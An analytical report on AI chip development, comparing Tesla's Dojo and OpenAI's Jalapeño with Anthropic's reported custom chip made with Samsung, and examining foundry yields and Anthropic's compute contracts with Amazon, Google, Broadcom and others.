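Tesla's first chip was a success. The company began designing it in 2016 to run driver-assistance software, and in 2019 the chip began replacing Nvidia's computers in new cars. Dojo, a supercomputer for training the same software on video, was more ambitious. Tesla presented Dojo's D1 chip in 2021. In 2024 Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, expected Dojo to provide the equivalent of about 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs by the end of the year, while Tesla was installing 50,000 H100s in Texas.

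In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Tesla was disbanding the Dojo team, after about 20 members had left to join a start-up. Musk confirmed that Dojo was over and called its second version "an evolutionary dead end". Tesla was designing new chips for its cars and robots, AI5 and AI6, and Musk thought they could do enough of the training too. He argued that it made no sense to divide Tesla's engineers between two very different designs.

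Musk reversed the decision in January 2026. With the AI5 design in good shape, he said Tesla would restart work on Dojo, this time for computing in space. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the AI developer xAI in February. In March Musk announced Terafab, a plan for Tesla and SpaceX to manufacture chips themselves, including some for satellites. xAI's existing data centres run on Nvidia's GPUs, so SpaceX's own chips are at about as early a stage as Anthropic's.

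Dojo shows the risk of designing more than one chip with limited staff. Separate chips for prefill and decode, which Zhang and colleagues simulated, could therefore be a poor choice for a team as small as Anthropic's, however much they would save on hardware.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the closest precedent for Anthropic's chip, because OpenAI is also an AI laboratory that had never made a chip before. OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled it on 24 June 2026, when testing had already begun, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Richard Ho, who had led work on Google's TPU, runs the programme. The only known figure for the team's size, from TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $10B chip deal with Broadcom* (2025), is 40 people in September 2025, two months before tape-out.

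OpenAI said in June that its chip took nine months from "initial design to manufacturing tape-out". A summary in the same announcement gave the nine months as the time from design to production, which is wrong because volume production only starts in 2027. "Initial design" is also vague. OpenAI's engineers gave a talk in August at Hot Chips, a chip industry conference, and ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported that the nine months ran from the first logic code to tape-out. The timeline shown there put the architecture concept in late 2024.

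In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI and Broadcom had already been working together for 18 months, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The length of OpenAI's chip project therefore depends on whether this earlier work is counted.

| Starting point | Approximate date | Months to tape-out in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Chan, second member of the chip programme, joins OpenAI | January 2024 | 22 |
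| Work with Broadcom begins | April 2024 | 19 |
| SemiAnalysis's date for the first hiring | Mid-2024 | 16 |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | 12 |
| First logic code | February 2025 | 9 |

Nine months is still very fast for a stage that Kundojjala and colleagues estimate usually takes 12 to 24. OpenAI believes this was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip, but that claim depends on excluding the work before and after those nine months. Google's 15 months for the first TPU included manufacturing and installation. If OpenAI installs its first systems in December 2026, as planned, Jalapeño will have taken about 22 months by the same measure, though it is far more complicated than the first TPU.

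OpenAI used an internal AI model to try out circuit designs and to simulate, check and change them faster. By its own figures, this made the matrix units 10 percent smaller and another group of arithmetic circuits 8 percent smaller, which left room for more computing power. Engineers could make major changes up to the day they froze the logic. Late changes had contributed to Braga's delay, so being able to test them quickly is valuable.

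Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* considered the schedule more important than the chip's performance. Shan and colleagues took the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credited heavy spending, practical design decisions and a very able team. Broadcom's long experience turning designs into silicon must have saved time too. OpenAI hasn't estimated how long the work would have taken without its models, so nobody can say how much of the time saved was due to AI.

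OpenAI published performance results for its Jalapeño chip on 25 August. It ran three open models on a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It then compared the results with the best ones for Nvidia's Blackwell GB200 and GB300 systems. Each cell below gives Jalapeño's figure first and Nvidia's second.

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens a second per kilowatt | Seconds for a complete answer | Highest speed for one user (tokens a second) |
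|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 / 1.80 | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 / 5.99 | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 / 5.31 | 694 / 182 |

The peak figures count prompt and answer tokens together and describe a busy system. The other two columns describe a nearly empty system, where Jalapeño's lead is larger. OpenAI also reported much larger ratios, such as 104 times the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek R1 at the highest speed the GB300 could reach. At that speed the GB300 serves very few people at once and produces only 118 tokens a second per kilowatt, so any faster system would have a huge advantage. The peak figures are a better guide to the cost of serving millions of people.

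Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, pointed out that OpenAI had compared its chip with a superseded product. OpenAI also divided throughput by the rated power of the chips alone, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300, which leaves out the power used by host processors, switches and other parts. A rack of 128 Jalapeño chips and its companion rack of host processors draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. When Shan and colleagues counted all the power a data centre draws, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell at almost every setting.

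Nvidia's Rubin is the fairer comparison because it also uses HBM4. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with results for Rubin that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. OpenAI cares more about tokens per megawatt because it is short of electrical power for its data centres, not money. Engineers were still tuning the software for both chips, so the results could shift in favour of either. The second version of Jalapeño, B0, should do about 25 percent more work per watt than the one OpenAI tested.

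Jalapeño generated one token at a time in these tests, while Rubin predicted several tokens ahead. Shan and colleagues expect that technique to cut Jalapeño's cost per token to between a third and a fifth. OpenAI's own tests suggest a much smaller gain on a busy system. When OpenAI let the GB300 predict several tokens on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput fell only from 1.7 times to 1.5, so the GB300 gained about 13 percent. Jalapeño's lead in response time shrank more, from 3.6 times to 2.2.

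Jalapeño may gain less than Nvidia's chips from this technique, which relies on idle arithmetic units. On 4-bit numbers, Jalapeño can do about 870 operations per byte it reads, compared with about 1,750 for Nvidia's Rubin. OpenAI chose to give each arithmetic unit more memory bandwidth, which suits decode according to the roofline model.

Under the June announcement, deployment "at gigawatt scale" was to start by the end of 2026. In August OpenAI told Axios that it expected only a limited number of systems this year. Shan and colleagues reported that OpenAI would collect reliability data with data-centre operators until January, and that its next target was 100 megawatts.

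OpenAI may later use a larger site for its Jalapeño chips. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that OpenAI was discussing leasing a data centre from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by SoftBank, to house about 300 megawatts of the chips. Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) relayed the report. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, placed the site near Austin, Texas, and noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

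At 160 kilowatts for every 128 chips, 300 megawatts could power about 240,000 chips, or somewhat fewer once cooling is included. That is half the number of Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier. The 300 megawatts is 3 percent of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI and Broadcom agreed in October 2025 to install by the end of 2029. Jalapeño's laboratory results show that an AI company's first chip can compete with Nvidia's, but OpenAI has yet to show that it can make and run such chips in large numbers.

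OpenAI's chip won't end the company's reliance on Nvidia. It isn't for training, and Ho told Axios that OpenAI would keep using chips from Nvidia, AMD and others.

### Where Anthropic differs

Anthropic is starting two years after OpenAI and more than a decade after Google. In August 2026, OpenAI was already well into developing its second chip and had begun planning a third, so Anthropic's first chip will probably compete with OpenAI's second or third. Nvidia, Google and Amazon will also have newer chips by then.

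Starting late has some advantages. Google had to work out what a chip for neural networks should look like, whereas Anthropic could hire Amir Salek from Google's chip programme and Chan from OpenAI's. AI models are also much better at chip design than they were when OpenAI started its programme. Anthropic's architects know that the workload will be language models, which Microsoft's engineers could not have known in 2019. But these advantages don't shorten manufacturing time at the foundry or secure Anthropic's supply of memory and packaging.

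Anthropic can also draw on its years of advising Amazon on Trainium. OpenAI's requests similarly shaped a supplier's chip, Braga, but they seem to have arrived late and caused trouble. Anthropic's advice could instead feed into the next generation of Trainium. But Anthropic learned less about the work Annapurna did out of its sight, such as verification and physical design, where first chips usually run late.

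The biggest difference from Google, Amazon and Microsoft is that Anthropic has no cloud business. If Amazon makes more Trainium chips than it needs, it can rent them to other companies, as it does to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google can do the same with its TPUs. Anthropic could use its chips only for Claude, so it would bear the whole loss if demand fell short or a new version of Claude ran badly on them.

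OpenAI has the same problem, but it may have found a partner to share the risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40 percent of the chips. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, so it could use the chips for that. Ho said OpenAI had no plans to sell Jalapeño to others because it needed so many itself, though Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reported that the company had left the possibility open. Anthropic's natural partners would be Amazon and Google, which both sell access to Claude. But both also make their own accelerators, so they would have little reason to buy a competing one.

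Spare Nvidia GPUs are much easier to pass on to another company than spare custom chips. Anthropic could take over a whole data centre of Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX at short notice because Claude already ran on them. No other company has software for a chip that exists only to run Claude. The safest course for Anthropic would be to order fewer of its own chips than it expects to need and rent other chips to cover the rest.

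## From July to October 2026, who would manufacture the chip

Samsung is the only foundry that press reports have linked to Anthropic's chip project. The reports described talks in early July, an order in mid-July and detailed specifications in October. The talks are well sourced, but the later claims are more specific and rest on weaker evidence.

### Talks, then a reported order

The Information published the first report on Thursday 2 July. Three people with direct knowledge of the project told it that Anthropic had begun early work on a chip and had talked to Samsung about manufacturing it. The Investor, a Korean business site that summarised the story, said Anthropic was considering Samsung's 2 nm process and its advanced packaging, and was also speaking to several chip design firms. Anthropic had not yet reached detailed design.

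Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, wrote that Anthropic had not decided what the chip would do, how powerful it would be or how it would fit into a server, and might still drop the project. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had nothing to add about Samsung. Samsung had not taken an official position, according to 박 (2026), in *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 2나노 검토…AI 칩 생산 논의*.

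Korean media had expected an order since 28 May, when Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron joined the round as "strategic infrastructure partners", and Anthropic mentioned their role in supplying "memory, storage and logic chips". Samsung is the only one of the three with a foundry for logic chips, so reports such as Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Foundry Likely to Win Anthropic "Claude AI Chip" Orders* took the phrase as a hint that Samsung would get the order. Saleem, writing for the technology site Wccftech, advised scepticism. Days earlier, Korean media had been just as excited about a deal between Samsung and the chip designer MediaTek, until MediaTek's chief executive denied it.

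On 14 July the Korean outlet NewsWorks reported that Samsung had secured the order. According to *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026), industry sources in the report inferred from the May announcement that Samsung was likely to win orders, and one unnamed insider said that the foundry division had decided to make Anthropic's chips. Other outlets repeated the claim. SamMobile (2026) described a secured contract, while TechNews' *台積電產能滿載效應浮現，三星傳搶下 Anthropic AI 晶片代工* (2026) said that Samsung was expected to get the order. These articles all rely on the same insider, so they are not independent confirmation.

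The estimate of Samsung's foundry backlog also became firmer as outlets repeated it. On 6 July, *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals* (Wang, 2026) cited industry sources who thought the backlog could approach 50 trillion won, about $33 billion. At that point Anthropic was only considering Samsung. Ten days later, *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (钟, 2026) gave the current backlog as nearly 50 trillion won and listed Anthropic's chip among the orders.

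Samsung may have decided to take the work, as the insider said, but it could not have had a normal production order because the chip had no detailed design. At most, the two companies could have agreed to reserve capacity or share the confidential design kit. Neither company is known to have confirmed an order by early December.

### The specifications reported in October

The earliest known version of the October claims is DonanımHaber's *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir*, published in Turkey on 7 October. The fullest is Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node*, published five days later. According to these reports:

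- Broadcom is handling the design and implementation.
- Samsung will make the chip on SF2, its 2 nm process, with a first run of about 200,000 chips.
- Each chip will do about 4,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers and have a rated power of 1,300 watts.
- It will have 192 gigabytes of HBM3E, the generation of high-bandwidth memory before HBM4, or 288 gigabytes if the design allows.

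HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) adds that Samsung will make the chip in South Korea and package it with I-Cube, one of its own advanced packaging methods.

It is unclear whether these figures came from an engineer on the project, a supplier or someone guessing. Design & Reuse reprinted a passage from TechPowerUp, which attributed them only to "the latest report", and HardverFokusz.hu gave no source. The Information's July account, which is much better sourced, said that Anthropic had not settled the chip's purpose or performance.

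The two accounts can both be true, because three months is long enough to set targets for speed, power and memory. The uncertainty about memory size would also fit an early plan. Eight 24-gigabyte stacks make 192 gigabytes, and eight 36-gigabyte stacks make 288. But the figures cannot describe a finished design, because the architecture was still unsettled in August.

Broadcom's role is plausible but unproven. On 24 July, Samsung and Broadcom announced a plan to work together on memory, manufacturing and packaging, worth more than $200 billion up to 2030. Kim (2026) called it a contract in *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*. The press release, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies* (2026), describes a memorandum of understanding. The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200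 billion chip deal with Broadcom* notes that this is not a binding contract.

The press release covers 2 nm manufacturing for Broadcom's products and does not mention Anthropic. It shows that Broadcom was prepared to design chips for Samsung's factories, which makes the October claim more believable. But it would also have made Broadcom and Samsung an obvious guess for anyone speculating about Anthropic's partners. The claim that Broadcom is designing the chip is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's job notices, in which Anthropic's engineers write the logic and a partner turns it into a layout.

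The specifications give more reason for doubt. The reported chip would do less 8-bit arithmetic than Google's Ironwood did in 2025. AMD's MI400 series, due in 2026, does 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, five times as many as the reported chip, and has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, according to Wccftech's *AMD's Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer*.

Modest arithmetic throughput might be deliberate for a chip meant for decode. The October reports didn't include the chip's memory bandwidth, but Ironwood gets 7.37 terabytes a second from 192 gigabytes of memory, and AMD's MI350 series gets 8 from 288 gigabytes of HBM3E. With similar bandwidth, Anthropic's chip would do about 500 to 540 operations per byte, a ratio between those of Trainium2 and Ironwood.

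The power figure is harder to explain. At 1,300 watts, the chip would read about 6 gigabytes a second per watt. Trainium2, which Amazon unveiled in 2023, reads about the same amount per watt if SemiAnalysis's estimate of 500 watts is right. The new chip would do only about 18 percent more arithmetic per watt than Trainium2, despite a much newer manufacturing process. Anthropic would have little reason to spend years on a chip that barely improves on one it can already rent.

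The choice of memory is also odd, because OpenAI's Jalapeño already uses HBM4 and Anthropic's chip would come years later. The reports give speed only for 8-bit integers, although makers of recent accelerators for language models mostly advertise speed in 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. The figures may describe a test chip or an early option that Anthropic later dropped, or they may be wrong. They are too uncertain to estimate how well Anthropic's chip will run Claude.

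### How much computing 200,000 chips would add

If the claims hold, 200,000 chips at 1.3 kilowatts each would draw 260 megawatts. That is about 5 percent of the 5 gigawatts Anthropic has agreed with Amazon, but it counts only the chips. Jalapeño's racks use about 550 watts per chip for host processors, switches and other parts. With the same allowance, Anthropic's chips would need 370 megawatts before cooling.

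That is somewhat more than the 300 megawatts Palazzolo and Gardizy give for SpaceX's Colossus 1. Anthropic's other agreements are far larger. Tom's Hardware lists 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027. With Amazon's 5 gigawatts, these total 10.5 gigawatts, so the first run of Anthropic's own chips would add about 3.5 percent.

TechPowerUp called 200,000 chips a low volume, since custom chip projects usually run to millions, and suggested that Anthropic was running a test, which would be expensive, of whether the project was viable. On paper, the chips would together do about a quarter more 8-bit arithmetic than the nearly half a million Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier. They could serve a popular Claude model but would not let Anthropic cancel any of its large agreements.

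### Why Samsung

TSMC, the leading foundry, has little 2 nm capacity left. Customers have booked its lines until 2028 or 2029, according to analysts cited by 钟. SamMobile reported that TSMC was prioritizing companies such as Apple, AMD, MediaTek and Nvidia. TSMC also plans to raise wafer prices by up to 10 percent from 2027, according to Radio Seoul's *Big Tech Turns to Samsung as TSMC Raises Prices, 2nm Yield Improves*.

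Samsung expects to start volume production in 2027 at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. According to Zafar, a Samsung engineer wrote in July that Tesla's AI5 chip had reached tape-out and that the Taylor plant would make it on a 2 nm process. This schedule would suit Anthropic because its own design will probably be ready no earlier than the end of 2027, and by then Samsung could have fixed the plant's early problems on Tesla's chip.

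Anthropic would need most of its wafers in 2028 and 2029, when some of TSMC's capacity may become available again. TSMC's full order book is therefore a stronger reason to reserve capacity at Samsung now than to rule out TSMC permanently. If the October claim that Samsung will make the chip in South Korea is true, the schedule for Samsung's Taylor plant would be less relevant.

Samsung can supply the memory and packaging as well as the logic dies. A customer that buys these from separate companies has to coordinate their schedules, and a missing part from any of them can delay the finished chip. Radio Seoul reports that Samsung's combined service can shorten development. Anthropic's 15-person chip team would probably value having fewer suppliers to manage, although a problem at Samsung could then interrupt the supply of all three.

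Samsung also needs customers more than TSMC does. Its foundry has lost money for years, and the foundry's president, Han Jin-man, told employees in June that it could return to profit by 2028. Anthropic would be an ordinary customer at TSMC, but at Samsung it might be important enough to get help from senior engineers and some influence over the process.

The May investment gives Samsung a financial interest in Anthropic's success. *Samsung, SK hynix invest in Anthropic as AI chip demand surges* (Moon, 2026) reported that the round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. But SK Hynix and Micron also took part, and neither could make the processor. Access to memory explains all three investments, so Samsung's is only weak evidence of a manufacturing agreement.

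### Yield and market share

The main argument against Samsung is its yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Korean reports in September 2025 estimated the yield of its first 2 nm phone processor at 50 percent, up from 30 percent early that year (TrendForce, 2025). But in March, SamMobile (2026) put the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process in the second half of 2025 at only about 20 percent, though it said the yield might since have reached 60 percent for some chips. In April, SamMobile (2026) still considered the yield too low to attract the largest orders.

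An investment firm estimated that Samsung's 2nm yield was below 40 percent, Sohail reported in *Samsung's 2nm GAA Yield Evaluations From One Investment Firm*. By August, Radio Seoul was reporting more than 60 percent. The estimates come from outside Samsung and may refer to different chips or versions of the process. Yields have probably improved, but the exact level is unknown.

Even a reliable yield figure for a phone processor would be a poor guide to the yield of an AI accelerator, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and any defect ruins the die. An 800-square-millimetre die, close to the largest a foundry can print, then works only if all eight of its 100-square-millimetre areas are free of defects. If 60 percent of 100-square-millimetre dies work, the chance of that is 0.6 to the eighth power, or about 1.7 percent.

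The table shows this model's estimates of how many wafers 200,000 chips would need, assuming that a wafer holds 65 large dies or 640 small ones and that each chip contains one large die or eight small ones.

| Yield of a small die | Yield of a large die | Wafers needed with one large die per chip | Wafers needed with eight small dies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.07% | 4.7 million | 6,300 |
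| 60% | 1.7% | 183,000 | 4,200 |
| 80% | 17% | 18,300 | 3,100 |
| 90% | 43% | 7,100 | 2,800 |

The figures for large dies are too pessimistic. Real defects tend to cluster, and an accelerator consists mostly of repeated blocks, so the manufacturer can switch off a faulty one. But the model shows why a foundry that is good enough for phone processors may not be good enough for AI chips. The choice of foundry also affects the architecture. Samsung could make small dies, test each one and package only those that work, but the dies would need fast links between them, which take up area and use power. Anthropic's architects therefore need to know early which foundry they will use.

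Samsung also has a much smaller market share than TSMC. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC had 38 percent and Samsung 4 percent of a broad market that includes packaging and test companies, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by The Investor. Among companies that only manufacture chips for others, TSMC's share is 73 percent, according to 钟.

A manufacturer's experience with similar chips matters more to Anthropic. TSMC makes the data-centre accelerators of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Samsung has made Tesla's car chips and has taken orders for inference chips from Groq, but it has much less experience with the largest accelerators. If Samsung made the chip and Broadcom were the design partner, Broadcom would probably have to redo and retest many circuits it developed for the TPU and Jalapeño, because they follow TSMC's design rules. That would reduce the time Anthropic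 saves by hiring an experienced partner.

### Which shortages would remain

As long as Samsung has spare capacity, a chip made there could add to the total supply of accelerators, unlike one made by TSMC. That spare capacity may not last. Financial News' *Anthropic, which is developing its own AI chips, may cooperate with Samsung* (2026) relays a report that Google is considering Samsung for part of its next TPU, and Radio Seoul names Amazon, Meta and Qualcomm among the companies interested in a second foundry. By 2029 Anthropic might compete with its suppliers for Samsung's wafers too.

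Samsung's packaging would also help Anthropic avoid the queue at TSMC. But the Broadcom memorandum covers packaging too, so a queue could form at Samsung.

High-bandwidth memory is a harder problem, because every large accelerator needs it and only three companies make it. The reported first run of Anthropic's chip would use 1.6 million stacks if each chip has eight. Reuters' *Samsung Elec, AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership* (2026) reported in March that Samsung had already agreed to expand supplies to AMD for its MI455X accelerators. Samsung also plans to supply Broadcom's next accelerators.

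A foundry order with Samsung might still help Anthropic get memory. According to a headline carried by Design & Reuse on 12 October, Samsung wanted foundry orders in return when AMD's chief executive visited to ask for HBM. If Samsung bargains this way, Anthropic could get memory sooner by having its chip made there, but another customer would then have to wait longer.

Making its own chip would not give Anthropic more electricity. The company would still need a site with several hundred megawatts of power, cooling and a grid connection, and it could run rented accelerators at the same site. The chip would ease the power shortage only if it produced more tokens per watt than the alternatives available in 2029, and the October specifications give little reason to expect that.

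## What the chip means for Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU

If Anthropic works as fast as OpenAI did, its own chip will reach data centres in large numbers around the end of 2029. By then Anthropic will still owe Amazon, Google and Microsoft roughly $150 billion under contracts that run into the 2030s, and it must pay whether or not it uses their chips. Anthropic disclosed the terms in its prospectus of 26 October 2026 and its November amendments, which give much more detail than its spring announcements.

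### The agreement with Amazon

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's technology, including future generations of Trainium, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the binding minimum at $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic must pay Amazon any shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

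*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic under the same agreement and offered up to $15 billion more. Anthropic can draw the additional money in $5 billion steps as it reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the additional amount at up to $20 billion, but the prospectus is the better source. Amazon's stake may not exceed 12 percent of Anthropic unless Amazon waives the limit.

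Amazon's stake in Anthropic is now worth more to Amazon than the contract between them. Amazon valued the stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's minimum spending under the contract averages $11 billion a year, so a rise of less than 5 percent in the stake's value would match a year of that revenue. Amazon would therefore probably gain from a chip that made Anthropic stronger, even if the chip took some work away from Trainium.

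### Google's chips and Broadcom's credit

Anthropic's largest cloud commitment is to Google, under a hosting agreement signed in March 2026 and amended several times up to October. Anthropic must now spend at least about $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, up from the $114.5 billion in the October prospectus. As with Amazon, it must pay any shortfall.

Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion. The final amount depends on prices, how much capacity arrives and where Anthropic can install it.

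Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares in March and offered to invest up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Google can defer some of that additional money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, though Anthropic says it has always exceeded them. Anthropic's access to the money also depends on conditions in its computing agreements with other companies. Google can own at most 14.99 percent of Anthropic.

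Broadcom, which develops the TPU with Google, leases equipment to Anthropic and lets it pay some of the rent on credit. The leases total $161.2 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Under an agreement dated 31 March, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its quarterly rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash.

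*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the notes carry 9 percent interest a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes and left them unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. That is expensive for a company with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the notes look more like a backup for a bad year than a normal way to pay.

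Broadcom also helps finance the Google chips that Anthropic uses. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion, bought the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. Forkast points out that this lets the lenders rely on Broadcom's credit rating instead of Anthropic's.

### The other suppliers

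The table lists the main agreements. Some of the amounts may overlap, so they should not be added up.

| Supplier | Chips | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach |
| Google and others | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery, price and deployment |
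| Broadcom | TPUs | $161.2 billion of leases | Five years | Anthropic can pay part of the rent in notes |
| Amazon | Mainly Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave from early 2027 on 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
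| AMD | AMD GPUs | 2 gigawatts | Unknown | AMD may invest up to $5 billion |

Anthropic gets Nvidia's GPUs through companies such as SpaceX and Microsoft. By Rijo's count, capacity agreements worth up to about $206 billion depend on those GPUs. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion.

The SpaceX agreement is much less binding than its size suggests. Anthropic will be spending about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The periods when neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice then, it would leave by about the end of June, after paying at most $22 billion for the seven months from December.

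### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from about $500 billion to $900 billion. In September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* put the total at $517 billion. On the day of the prospectus, Forlini reported in Fortune that it was $542 billion to $567 billion. Within three days, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) both put the total at about $800 billion.

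Forlini's figure consists of $417 billion of signed agreements and the $125 billion to $150 billion estimate for later TPUs. Forlini separately reported $125.2 billion of rent over five years and the $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Adding both to the figure gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which fits the higher estimates well.

The fit may still be a coincidence. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, warns that the measures in the prospectus overlap. It also lists $265.6 billion of minimum purchases, $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by 30 June, and about $245 billion of minimum obligations that Anthropic added later. Those total about $832 billion without the estimate for later TPUs, so two different sums come to roughly $800 billion.

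Forlini wrote that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of agreements on 31 December 2025. But by Global Data Center Hub's figures, Anthropic's minimum purchases and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion at that date, so the $417 billion must be from a later date.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus left the total blank and that the 2 November amendment put it at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The 10 November amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, which is the best figure to use. Anthropic left its estimate for later TPUs out of its table of obligations. If the total also excludes that estimate, adding it brings the figure to slightly more than $1 trillion.

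EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this money is due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045, when Anthropic could have its own chips in use.

### Suppliers that are also investors, customers and competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with computing power, own shares in it, sell Claude to their cloud customers, use Claude themselves and develop competing models. Sales through their clouds make up nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic pays them fees on those sales. Anthropic called these relationships "multifaceted and complex" in its prospectus.

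Anthropic warned investors that suppliers short of chips could "prioritize their own compute needs", as quoted by Forlini. It also warned that suppliers could learn how its business works and how much computing it needs, and use this to compete.

The main danger from Anthropic's suppliers is the influence they have through the chips they deliver and the conditions on their money, not through shareholder votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mostly hold shares that carry no vote except where the law requires one. Broadcom, Google and Amazon together offered up to $77 billion of further financing, and Google and Amazon tied theirs partly to Anthropic's computing agreements.

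An in-house chip would only partly reduce the first danger to Anthropic. Amazon could not keep Anthropic's chips for itself, but a foundry such as Samsung, or a maker of high-bandwidth memory, could still give priority to a larger customer.

The second danger affects the work on Trainium. Anthropic's engineers have advised Annapurna on each new generation, and to do this well they have to explain what Claude will need two or three years ahead. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers could use this kind of knowledge against it. If Anthropic designs its own chip, it can use the knowledge without sharing it with Amazon.

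The prospectus lists four kinds of hardware in its "multi-chip compute architecture", and Anthropic's own chip is not one of them. That isn't evidence against the project, since a chip whose design is unfinished cannot be part of a working system, and large payments for wafers would be at least a year away.

### Anthropic Direct

The prospectus also describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases chips itself and installs them in data centres that other companies, including Fluidstack, build and run for it. Anthropic expects this to provide a growing share of its computing and to have "long-term economic advantages". The first such site opened in 2026.

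Anthropic commits to a building before it commits to the chips. It signs a long lease for a site with electricity, and the developer borrows against the lease to pay for construction. Anthropic usually orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it can choose the chips during construction. In the first half of 2026, it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment.

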